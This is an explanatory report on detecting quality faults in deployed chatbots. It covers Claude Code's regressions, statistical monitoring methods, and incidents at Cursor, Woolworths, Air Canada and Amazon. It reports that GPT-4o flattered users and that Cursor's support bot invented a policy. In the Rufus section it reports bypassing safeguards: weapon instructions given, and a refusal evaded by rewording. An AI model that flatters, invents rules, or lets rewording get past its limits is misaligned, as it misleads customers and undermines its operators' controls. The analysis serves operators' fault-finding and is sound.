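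InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes the three changes as overlapping, but only the first two overlapped, from 26 March to 7 April. Between 10 and 16 April, none of the three was active in the current version of the program. Someone who had a bad session on 13 April may have been running an old version, or may have met a one-off error or a fault missing from Anthropic's list. The date and version number together rule out all three published causes for anyone who had updated, but a complaint without them can't be sorted.

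### Why the first complaints looked like normal variation

In both years Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. A service with millions of users gets complaints every day, many about one-off errors or tasks too hard for the model. When a new fault appears, engineers at first see only a slight increase in the total.

The added complaints also had little in common. On 31 August 2025, one user might have reported Thai characters, another a poor answer from a misrouted session, and a third no trouble. Each fault affected different models and platforms on different dates, so no single explanation fit all the reports. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them to a load balancing change they considered standard.

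Anthropic's tests did not settle the matter, partly because test scores also vary from run to run. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that checks only the final result can miss errors that a user watching the work would have seen. Small differences in scores also mean little unless the tests are very large. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites the security firm Veracode's finding that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1. A tester would need about 39,000 tasks for each model to distinguish those two rates reliably.

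In 2026, staff use of the product was also a poor guide to faults. Many employees ran a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features, and an internal-only experiment made the idle-session bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested public versions. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

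The bug also appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and few tests include such a wait. Some customers routinely worked this way, though Anthropic calls it a corner case. The developer Simon Willison had 11 idle sessions open when he read Anthropic's account, and he estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones (Willison, 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

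Anthropic's privacy rules limit how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The rules protect customers, but in 2025 they also kept engineers from examining many of the failures they needed to reproduce. An operator can partly avoid this conflict by storing technical details, such as the server and software version, separately from the text, so that engineers can count complaints by server without reading the conversations.

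### The users' case and the Laurenzo audit

Many users felt that Anthropic had dismissed them. Nolan reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and users were largely to blame, and later presented some of the changes as benefits. Some customers said they felt "gaslit", and others cancelled their subscriptions. Many suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and quietly rationing it. Anthropic replied that it never intentionally degrades its models, but acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Whatever the motive, the users were right that Claude Code reasoned less by default after 4 March.

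Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, filed the best-known complaint on Claude Code's public GitHub page. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* quotes her as writing that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences. The evidence was an analysis of 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* notes that Claude wrote the report. The same totals appear in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which was also written by Claude and is apparently based on one person's logs.

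The most useful measure in that text is the number of files the model read for each edit it made. A program can count this without grading any answers, and running more sessions doesn't by itself change it. The model read 6.6 files per edit between 30 January and 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Over a similar period, the user's interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per thousand tool calls.

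InfoQ finds that the symptoms align closely with Anthropic's three causes, but the dates fit poorly. Most of the decline in the weekly ratio came before the first of the three changes, when Anthropic lowered the default effort in the week of 4 March. The ratio fell from 21.8 in the last week of January to 6.3 in the first week of February, and none of the changes that Anthropic has described explains that drop. It then fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 in the next, and was still 2.5 in the week of 4 March. The ratio may depend heavily on the kind of work the user was doing.

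Other figures are weaker. The user had written a small program that caught phrases such as "good stopping point" and made the model continue. It fired 173 times after 8 March and, according to benvanik, never before. But the user built it in response to the problem and added each phrase after a specific incident, so the earlier zero may only mean that nobody was counting. Searching the old transcripts for the same phrases would give a fair comparison. The user also ran more sessions at once, up from 1–3 in February to 5–10 or more in early March, which would raise any raw count.

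Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on GitHub and, as bcherny, on the forum Hacker News. He objected that a display setting had stopped the logs from showing the model's reasoning in March, without reducing the reasoning itself. This answers only part of the analysis, since benvanik's text estimated the length of hidden reasoning from a signature attached to each block, and that estimate had already fallen by two thirds in late February. For the earlier decline, Cherny pointed to the medium default and to "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason, but only adaptive thinking, introduced with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, came early enough to explain it.

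When another user complained of rushed work on high effort, Cherny asked for the session's identifier to see whether there was a fault or "if it's within variance". A third user sent five sessions. Cherny found that every request in them had used high effort, which ruled out the default setting as the cause. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a software version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off. The user did, and soon reported more poor results. Other users asked why the GitHub complaint remained closed when Cherny had just described a possible fault in the model. Anthropic's list of three causes does not include adaptive thinking, so it is unclear whether the company considers the matter solved.

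### How many answers it takes to see a fault

This example uses invented error rates with the real shares of misrouted traffic. If 5% of answers are normally bad and every answer affected by the fault is bad, the overall share of bad answers rises to 5.76% when the fault reaches 0.8% of traffic, and to 20.2% when it reaches 16%.

To compare a rate p₁ before a change with a rate p₂ after it, a tester needs roughly

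n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

graded answers from each period. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For the smaller fault this works out at 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0543) / 0.0076², or about 14,000 answers before and another 14,000 after. For the larger fault, about 70 on each side are enough.

If the records show which server produced each answer, the tester can compare the affected servers with the rest. Three answers from the affected servers would all be bad, which would happen by chance once in 8,000 times at the normal rate of bad answers. The fault's share of traffic then no longer matters, as long as the tester can find a few answers from those servers.

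Real faults are usually milder, and Claude's ability to recover from mistakes makes them milder still. The last column of the table shows the case where only 15% of the affected answers are bad.

| What the tester compares | Answers needed on each side if all affected answers are bad | If 15% of them are bad |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic before and after, fault in 0.8% | 14,000 | 1.2 million |
| All traffic before and after, fault in 16% | 70 | 3,300 |
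| Affected servers with the others | A handful | 140 |

No operator will grade 2.4 million answers to find a fault that triples the error rate for one customer in 125, but grading 280 takes a few days' work. These figures hold only if the answers are independent, so with sticky routing the tester should take only one answer from each session.

### Version tags and comparison by slice

An operator can compare slices only if it tagged each answer with the relevant property at the time. Besides the version and server, the Claude faults suggest less obvious tags, such as the effort setting, input length, batch size and time since the user's last message. Using that last tag, an engineer could have separated Claude Code sessions with an hour's break from those without one and checked both groups for repetition.

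The log of changes should include routine ones. On 29 August 2025, a load balancing change turned a small fault into a large one, even though it did not alter the model, the prompt or the documents.

A company that rents its model can record its own prompt, documents and software, but usually can't see which of the supplier's servers handled a request. A shop with a returns assistant on Sonnet 4 might have spent that August searching its own pages for an error that was on Anthropic's side. To check, it could have sent the same fixed questions through another route to the model, such as Amazon's cloud, where misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests. Once the supplier publishes the dates of a fault, the company can review its logged answers from that period and contact customers who received wrong ones.

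Published dates can be imprecise. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public incident log from that September, dates the end of a fault in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 to 5 September, while the later engineering account dates the first rollback to 4 September. The log's 9 September entry also lists two faults instead of three. An operator looking for affected answers should include a few days on either side of the published dates.

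### Control charts

Slice comparison works best when somebody already suspects a change. For routine monitoring, factories have long used control charts. Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, devised them in the 1920s to separate two kinds of cause behind variation in manufactured goods. Common causes are the many small influences that make every day's output differ a little. Special causes are distinct events, such as a worn tool or a bad delivery of material. Engineers who look for a reason behind every small rise waste time and may make things worse by adjusting a process that was working normally.

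An operator can chart a chatbot's faults by grading a random sample of answers each day and plotting the share that are bad. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the limits of the normal range as p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the usual share and n is the number of answers in each sample. With a usual share of 5% and 400 answers a day, the square root is 0.0109 and the limits are 1.7% and 8.3%, so the operator investigates any day with 34 or more bad answers. If nothing has changed, such a day comes about once in 16 months.

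Such a chart would show about 81 bad answers on the first full day that the fault reached 16% of traffic. The fault that reached 0.8% would raise the daily average from 20 to 23, and the chart would signal it only about once in two months. The chart is designed to ignore small changes, though many users would say it doesn't work.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at finding small changes that last. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a software manual, recommends it for shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations, and a rise from 20 to 23 is a shift of 0.7. The operator picks a reference value halfway between the normal and the faulty average, here 21.5. Each day, the operator adds the number of bad answers minus 21.5 to a running total, resetting it to zero whenever it would turn negative. Normally the total tends to fall by 1.5 a day and stays near zero. With the small fault, it rises by about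 1.5 a day and would pass an alarm level of 30 in just under three weeks. For a fault that began on 5 August, the alarm would come around 24 August, several days before the load balancing change. False alarms would be more than a year apart.

JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts* has a simulated example in which the average shifts at the 36th sample and the cumulative-sum chart signals the shift at the 43rd. The delay occurs because the chart has to accumulate weak evidence. An operator can also keep the ordinary chart, which catches large faults on the first day.

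Neither chart detects a fault that was there from the start. The furniture shop's old returns page makes a fifth of its returns answers wrong every week, so those errors are already part of the normal rate from which the shop calculates its limits. In Shewhart's scheme the page is a common cause, even though deleting it would stop the errors. The MyCity chatbot's chart could likewise have stayed steady while the chatbot told every landlord to refuse vouchers.

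### False finds when many slices are searched

Once every answer has a dozen tags, an analyst can produce hundreds of slices in an afternoon. If 200 slices are all healthy and the analyst accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, about ten will look faulty. Similarly, separate control charts for 500 slices, with upper limits like those above, would together raise about one false alarm a day. Extra rules for spotting patterns add more, as NCSS's *P Charts* warns, and using several at once makes false alarms very frequent.

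To test the rumour that Claude gets worse at busy times, benvanik's text compares the estimated length of reasoning in different hours of the day. Before 8 March the highest hourly figure was 2.6 times the lowest, and afterwards it was 8.8 times. The text cites this as evidence that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to load. But the highest hour, 1 a.m., has only 13 blocks of reasoning and the second highest has 50, while most have several hundred. Without those two hours, the ratio falls to 2.6, the same as before 8 March.

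A simple protection is to divide the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of slices. For 200 slices, 5% becomes 0.025%. If 5% of answers are normally bad, three bad answers out of three from a broken server would still meet that threshold, since the probability of getting them by chance is 0.0125%. Weak effects in small slices wouldn't meet it, so the analyst should treat those as suggestions and test them on new answers. It also helps to look for a logged change that could explain the result. A server that starts producing bad answers in the hour of a software update is much more suspicious than one that produced them on two Tuesdays.

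### Fixed live tests

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users. A test on a separate machine would not have found the misrouting, because the fault was in the path real requests took.

The best test questions are ones that a working system almost never gets wrong and a faulty one does. Suppose the operator sends 1,000 test questions a day and 0.8% go to the wrong servers, affecting about eight answers. Eight extra failures are hard to notice if the questions normally fail 5% of the time, because about fifty fail anyway. But if they normally fail one time in a thousand, the count rises from one to about nine, which would happen by chance roughly once in a million days. Very easy questions may not be suitable, since a faulty system may still answer them correctly. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic developed new tests specifically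 to tell working versions from broken ones. Each test should also start a new session, or sticky routing will keep sending the questions to the same server.

A program can detect some failures without test questions. For example, Thai characters are so rare in answers to English messages that a program can check every answer for them, except answers to translation requests. Anthropic has added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

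### Gradual rollout and removing prompt lines

An operator can limit the damage from a new version by giving it to a small share of users first. If a randomly chosen 1% get the new version, the operator can compare them with everyone else on the same days, so holidays and news stories affect both groups equally. With 1,000 graded answers from the new version and many more from the old one, the operator would usually detect a rise in bad answers from 5% to about 7%.

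Anthropic already released changes to small groups in 2025 and still missed the faults, so the method depends on grading answers well enough to see the difference. Trials also have to run long enough, since one that ends after 20 minutes can't reveal a bug that appears after an hour of inactivity. For changes that could make the model less capable, Anthropic has promised a broader set of tests, gradual rollout, and "soak periods", in which a new version runs for some time before wider release. It also wants more of its staff to use the public version of Claude Code.

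System prompts need a different comparison, because one release may change several lines. To find the harmful instruction in April 2026, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt and tested each version, a method called ablation. Anthropic reported a 3% drop but not the scores it was based on. If the score fell from 80% to 77%, confirming the drop would take about 2,900 independent runs of each version. Testing a 40-line prompt in full and then with each line removed in turn would take about 119,000 runs, though using the same questions for every version reduces the number.

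Such a search can also produce false positives. Anthropic reports a drop on one test in a broader set, which chance might explain. However, the drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and removing one line about length was easy. Removing single lines can also miss a fault that two lines cause independently, since either line is enough to sustain it. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user said instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after the announced removal. A public version history of the prompt would let users check which wording they had and when.

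All these methods need a measure that gets worse when the chatbot does. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training had given new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. All ChatGPT users of GPT-4o received the faulty model, so comparing servers would not have revealed the fault. OpenAI had tested the new version against the old one on a small group of users, and those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went by the favourable ratings. It completed the release on 25 April and began a full rollback on 28 April, and a control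 chart of thumbs-down ratings might well have shown an improvement between those dates.

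## Air Canada, Cursor and Woolworths: what to do with a single strange answer

Anthropic could compare servers because it had millions of answers. Most operators start with one strange answer forwarded by one customer, and must decide whether to apologise and close the case or search the records of everyone else who asked.

One complaint is often better evidence of a recurring fault than it looks. Suppose one in 50 customers who get a bad answer complains. The operator then has a 2% chance of hearing about an error that affected one person, but a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of hearing about a fault that affected 50. Even if isolated errors are ten times as common as such faults, about three-quarters of the cases the operator hears about are faults. If half of all affected customers complained, the share would be only 17%. A complaint about a plausible wrong answer, which few people notice, therefore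 justifies a wider search for similar cases than a complaint about a bizarre one that many people post online.

### Cursor's one-device policy

Cursor is a program for writing code with AI, made by Anysphere. In April 2025 some users kept getting logged out when they switched computers. One of them, the Reddit user BrokenToasterOven, wrote to customer support and got a reply from a chatbot called "Sam". Sam said that Cursor was meant for "one device per subscription as a core security feature" (quoted in Fisher, 2025, *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*), but Anysphere had no such rule.

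Other Reddit users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. About three hours later, the company corrected the answer in the same discussion. NDTV's *AI Gone Wild* (2025) quotes the reply from cofounder Michael Truell, who wrote "We have no such policy" and blamed "a front-line AI support bot".

It is less certain how many customers Sam misinformed. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* carries a report from The Register that "some folks" got the answer, and a New York Times article excerpted in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, refers to "several customers". Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, also uses the plural. But none gives a count, the press coverage quotes only one email, and the reports may all go back to the same Reddit post. Truell mentioned a refund for one developer, who had raised the issue.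 Anysphere could have counted the emails Sam sent, but it does not appear to have published a count.

The logouts were real. On Cursor's forum, users in *[BUG?] Multiple Active Sessions Created When Logging In* found that a single login on version 0.48.9 opened more than ten sessions, while version 0.48.7 opened one. The extra sessions apparently pushed out older ones, including the login on the user's other computer. Truell later attributed this to a race condition, a bug whose result depends on which of two operations finishes first. It occurred on slow connections.

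The bug therefore led customers to send support nearly identical questions that no help page answered. The company had also just changed session security, so a deliberate security rule was a plausible explanation. If several customers did get the invented rule, the fault was systematic.

Sam may also have drawn on replies in Cursor's forum. In the thread *2nd Computer on PRO license?*, people replying mentioned a device limit that was not "explicitly written anywhere", put it at three, and warned that using several machines at once might get an account flagged for abuse. In *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, a company representative agreed that customers could use Cursor on only "one machine at a time", but blamed the logouts on recent changes to the software. Nobody outside Anysphere knows whether Sam's software searched the forum, or whether all these replies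 came before Sam's email. If Sam did use them, it turned a vague limit on simultaneous use into a strict limit of one device.

Truell's correction left the policy vague, and an operator can't count wrong answers until somebody has decided what the right answer is. When v-machine asked about the policy in *macOs with virtualized Fedora*, apparently after the incident, the replies still advised against using one account on two machines at once.

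Each fault also made the other harder to notice. A customer who believes that logouts are company policy has no reason to report a bug. Once Anysphere fixed the bug, customers stopped asking the question that led Sam to invent a rule. The company also began to label AI replies to support emails, which lets customers see who wrote an answer but doesn't make it more accurate. Anysphere could test whether Sam would do the same again by describing an imaginary malfunction that no document explains and checking whether Sam says it doesn't know the cause.

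### Woolworths and Olive's mother

The Australian supermarket chain Woolworths has had an assistant called Olive since 2018, which now handles many of its support calls. In February 2026, callers reported that when they gave their date of birth, Olive began talking about its mother, who it said was born in the same year. Roche (2026), in *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses*, quotes a customer who had only wanted to reschedule a delivery. New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2026), quotes someone whose mother had heard Olive claim to be a real person and recall its mother's "angry voice".

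A month earlier, Woolworths had announced that it would upgrade Olive with Google's Gemini models, so a language model making up a family was an obvious explanation. Roche treats the episode as a warning about generative AI without safeguards. In a statement printed in Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats*, however, the company said that a team member had years earlier written several responses about birthdays to make Olive more personal, and that it had recently removed them.

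Most of the evidence supports the company. Several callers heard a similar remark after the same trigger, and Roche reports that customers were not due to get the Gemini upgrade until later in the year. But Olive was not running on old scripts alone. Wilson, in *Woolworths AI assistant keeps telling people that it has a mother*, found that Genesys, a supplier of call-centre software, had published an account of Woolworths using Google's AI for Olive's voice. The memory of an angry voice, which was reported second-hand, also doesn't sound much like a line about birthdays. And Woolworths has not explained why lines written years ago drew so many complaints in one month, although a rise in the number of calls Olive handled might explain it.

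Woolworths could find out whether the line came from a script or a model by searching its script files for the word "mother" and then giving Olive the same date of birth ten times. A script would normally produce identical sentences each time, whereas a model would usually vary them. If the line is in the files but the wording still varies, a model is probably rephrasing the script.

The repair depends on whether the line was scripted or generated by a model. An employee can delete a scripted line in minutes and confirm with a few more calls that it is gone. If a model had made up Olive's mother, deleting old scripts would change nothing. Woolworths would have to change the system prompt or the model, then test whether Olive invented other personal details. Wrongly blaming a model for a scripted line could lead Woolworths to postpone the Gemini upgrade while the old script kept running.

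Olive had a systematic fault, because an identifiable condition, the date of birth, repeatedly triggered answers that customers disliked. This was true even though, by Woolworths' account, Olive worked as an employee had designed it to.

Olive also had trouble with prices. In the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026), Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, separates this problem from Olive's talk about its mother. Testers had found wrong prices for basic items, and when Gal asked what a product cost, Olive checked whether it was in stock and explained the pickup fees. A language model has no access to today's prices unless the software looks them up, so Gal suspects a weak connection to live data. Removing the birthday lines would not have corrected the prices, which matter more to shoppers.

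### Triage of a single complaint

An operator with one complaint can preserve the transcript, replay it, check what the model was shown, search past sessions for the same claim, find the people affected, and then correct the fault. The order matters because an early correction destroys evidence. Once an employee edits the returns page, for example, nobody can replay the question against the old version.

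The operator should preserve the transcript by copying the session and everything needed to replay it. For a bot like Sam, the record is in a mailbox, and for one like Olive, it may be a sound recording. If the operator can't find a matching session, the customer may have used another channel, the logs may be incomplete, or the report may be false.

**The operator should replay the question.** The New York case shows how many runs are needed to detect a fault of a given frequency. The wording of the answers is also informative, as it was with Olive. The same claim in different words suggests that something in the text keeps leading the model to it. The operator should also replay the question without the earlier turns of the session. If the failure then disappears, the conversation helped to cause it, perhaps because the customer had already stated the false rule and the model accepted it.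 If no replay reproduces the failure, a one-off error is more likely but not certain.

**Check what the model was shown.** This step often identifies the repair.

| What the record contains | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong claim itself | A stale page or an old script | Correct or delete the text |
| A vague statement resembling the claim | The model overstated it, as Sam may have done | Write the exact rule in one place |
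| Nothing on the subject | The model filled a gap | Add the information, or pass such questions to a person |
| The right information | A conflicting instruction, a misreading or a one-off error | Use the replays to decide which |
| No sign that the message reached the model | A filter or a scripted reply | Change the filter or script |

Fisher gives an example that may belong in the last row. The chatbot of the bank Virgin Money reprimanded a customer for using the word "virgin". Fisher calls this a hallucination, the usual term for something a model makes up and states confidently, but a reaction to one word looks more like a bad-language filter. If so, every customer who typed the bank's name risked the same reprimand, and a better model would not have fixed the problem.

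The operator can search past sessions for the same claim. The search has to cover meaning as well as wording, since "one device per subscription" might appear elsewhere as "a single machine". A model judge can read every session on the topic and mark those that contain the claim, while a person checks a sample of the rest for misses. Suppose 300 customers asked about logouts and 12 were told of the invented rule. The failure probability is about 4%, so ten replays would all miss the problem two times out of three, but the search would find the 12 sessions. If all 12 customers wrote after a certain date or used the same version, the operator has a condition to investigate. If nobody else among the 300 got the claim, the failure probability is probably below 1%, and "one-off error" is a reasonable provisional label.

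**The operator should find the people affected.** Some of the 12 may have ignored the answer, while others cancelled or paid for a second subscription. Matching the sessions with account records shows who needs a refund as well as an apology. If customers chat anonymously, the operator can look for the consequences instead. For example, an airline whose chatbot had promised late refunds could check the refund requests it refused. The operator can also post a notice on the chatbot's page.

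**Correcting the fault** means removing the cause, telling the people affected, and replaying the original question to check the repair. When the error was a one-off with no cause to remove, the customer still needs the right answer.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known legal case about a chatbot concerned one answer to one customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page that excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at the ordinary price, applied six days after the first purchase, and did not get the reduction.

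In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, treated the chatbot's statement as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

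Air Canada also pointed to the correct page. Rivers replied that it had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline cited the terms of its tariff but did not supply the relevant part. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 including interest and fees. The damages seem to be C$20 too low, because two sums in the decision are each out by C$10 in the airline's favour.

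The customer did not have to prove that the chatbot had misled anyone else. It was enough that the customer reasonably believed a wrong answer and suffered a loss as a result, and the same reasoning would apply if the chatbot had answered everybody else correctly. Whether an error is systematic or one-off therefore matters less for blame than for deciding what to repair and whom to compensate.

The tribunal never learned what caused the wrong answer, because Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it used. Moffatt used the chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the answer may well have come from a script. If it did, everyone who asked about bereavement fares could have received the same answer until somebody changed it. In February 2023 an employee admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot's words were "misleading" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update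 the chatbot. The decision does not mention any search for other customers who had received the same answer.

How often a fault occurs could still affect blame in another case, since negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care. An operator that tested its chatbot and corrected the answer within a day would have a better defence than one that knew about the fault for months. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

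The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere. Writing in the English barristers' magazine *Counsel*, Wong argues that the principles for human advisers should also apply to chatbots, but notes that English law still has no authoritative ruling. In Germany, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm has since held a medical practice liable for what the chatbot on its website told consumers. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that this court, too, rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party.

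### A possible duty to find other customers

Moffatt noticed the error and pursued it for more than a year. Other customers might have paid the full fare without learning that the chatbot had misinformed them. A legal article published by Mondaq argues that even if a company shows that its chatbot had no authority to waive a fee or change a contract, it may still have to investigate the error, find out whether it affected other users, and repair the harm, depending on the circumstances. This duty depends on the law that governs the service, and the article does not claim that every wrong answer creates it. An operator that has searched its sessions for the same error and recorded the result is in a better position if the question comes up.

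Mondaq's article also describes a failure that such a search would miss. A bank customer might type "That transfer was not mine" and get a polite, accurate reply but no further action. Under Regulation E, a US rule on electronic transfers, notice of an error starts a formal procedure at the bank if it meets certain conditions. Whether a message to a chatbot counts as notice depends on its content, the channel and what the bank has told its customers. The customer may lose a right if nobody deals with the dispute. After one such complaint, the operator should search customers' messages as well as the chatbot's answers.

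### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines two terms close to intended use and steering. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Getting a returns assistant to do homework would fit this definition, because people have done the same with many chatbots. The provider is roughly the developer, but a shop that has a chatbot built on a rented model and offers it under its own name can also count as the provider.

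The Act's strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Their providers must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and must collect and analyse data on how the systems perform after release. They must report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them. Overpaying for an airline ticket is very unlikely to qualify as a serious incident, which is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

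These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices.

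Most customer service chatbots fall outside both groups, because answering questions about orders, opening hours or returns is not a listed use. The intended purpose matters more than the industry. A bank's chatbot that explains how to apply for a loan is normally not high-risk, but one that assesses the applicant's creditworthiness is. Likewise, a city's chatbot can explain the rules for a benefit without being high-risk, but it is high-risk if it decides who is eligible.

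One duty in the Act also covers ordinary chatbots. Since August 2026, providers of AI systems that deal directly with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A chatbot's support email signed "Sam", with no AI label, would probably break this rule.

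## Amazon's Rufus: signs that a shopping assistant is being used for something else

A customer who gets a wrong answer may complain, but someone who gets free programming help from a shop's chatbot has no reason to, so the operator usually learns of it from a public post or its own records. One of the best-documented examples is Rufus, an assistant that Amazon added to its shopping app and website in February 2024. Amazon both developed and operated Rufus, and at launch called it an "expert shopping assistant" for questions on "a variety of shopping needs".

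### What users got Rufus to do

By July 2024, a post on Twitter had shown Rufus answering questions unrelated to products. Dror and Lanyado (2024), researchers at Lasso Security, a firm that sells protection for chatbots, then tested it. In *Bad Rufus*, they reported that it gave them instructions for a weapon without their having to trick it, and that it refused to find them a T-shirt but listed sellers of a hazardous chemical.

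On 6 March 2026, a user posted Rufus's answer to a robotics question and recommended the assistant as a free way to use Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* confirms that the formula in the answer was correct. In the site's own attempts, Rufus explained the difference between two families of processor on the first try and broke off partway through an answer about the AI industry's prospects. All other attempts failed. A reader objected that a laptop buyer might well ask the processor question. When the Italian technology site Punto Informatico repeated the question for *L'assistente AI di Amazon va oltre lo shopping*, the answer ended with links to laptops.

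In April 2026 CIO.com, a magazine for IT managers, described posts in which Amazon's chatbot wrote a short program and gave a recipe for spaghetti bolognese. The article, *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), refers to a customer service bot and never names Rufus. It reports that the magazine reproduced the misuse, but not how many attempts this took, so it shows that users could get the chatbot to do unrelated tasks but not how often they succeeded. They could do this through ordinary conversation, without technical skill.

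Neither CIO.com nor Tom's Hardware printed a comment from Amazon. Researchers had earlier found a separate security flaw in Rufus, which led to improvements, according to Mozilla's *The 0Din Discovery That Strengthened Amazon’s AI Shopping*. On 13 May 2026 Amazon merged Rufus into a new assistant, Alexa for Shopping, which it was still promoting in August. Customers must sign in to use the new assistant. Amazon's help page *About Alexa for Shopping* warns that the assistant may send people elsewhere if they ask for something like a timer. Amazon's announcement does not discuss whether the new assistant is harder to steer than Rufus.

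### Why the instruction did not hold

Amazon says Rufus sent each question to one of several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova and a model built on the shop's data. Claude and Nova are general-purpose models, so they can still write code and essays when their system prompt is about shopping. The prompt makes shopping answers more likely, but the user's message can make other answers even more likely. Nik Kale of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, told CIO.com that such a prompt is "a suggestion, not an enforcement mechanism".

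Chema Alonso, a vice president at the internet company Cloudflare, demonstrated this in Prague with a comics shop's chatbot. Brejlová reports in *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* that the chatbot refused to write a program when he asked openly, but wrote one after he reworded the request in everyday language.

A keyword filter wouldn't have solved the problem, because it matches words rather than the purpose of a request. If Amazon blocked "Python", customers couldn't ask about Python textbooks, while a user who described a calculation in plain English would still get the code. The filter can also mistake an unrelated request for a shopping question because of a word in it. Tom's Hardware suggests that Rufus may have taken the sensors in the robotics question for products. A scope filter that classifies requests by meaning does better, though it also makes errors.

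Amazon also defined Rufus's intended use very broadly. It invited customers to ask about the weather in Rome in April, and showed Rufus suggesting meals that take less than 15 minutes to make. A shop that sells tomatoes and pasta has a good reason to answer a question about bolognese, so of CIO.com's two examples, only the program is clearly outside the intended use.

### Six signals in the session records

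The simplest signal is the number of tokens in an answer. Kale puts a normal exchange about an order or opening hours at 200 to 300 tokens, and a standard programming exercise at more than 2,000. An alert at 1,500 would therefore catch most coding requests, but it would miss a short poem or a program requested in small pieces. It would also flag some legitimate requests. An opinion column, *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), gives the hypothetical example of somebody who has booked a restaurant table for 12, pastes in everyone's dietary needs and asks which dishes would suit them. The answer would be long, and it might win the restaurant a regular customer.

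Session length helps identify people who keep working with the chatbot, such as those who have it correct a program it has just written. These sessions cost more than the number of messages suggests, because the model rereads the earlier turns each time. If every turn adds 300 tokens, the model processes about 63,000 tokens over 20 turns (300 × (1 + 2 + … + 20)), compared with 6,000 for 20 separate questions, although storing the processed text reduces the cost. Session length misses anyone who asks for one essay and leaves. Honest customers with long sessions often have the hardest problems, such as a missing parcel that the chatbot keeps failing to trace.

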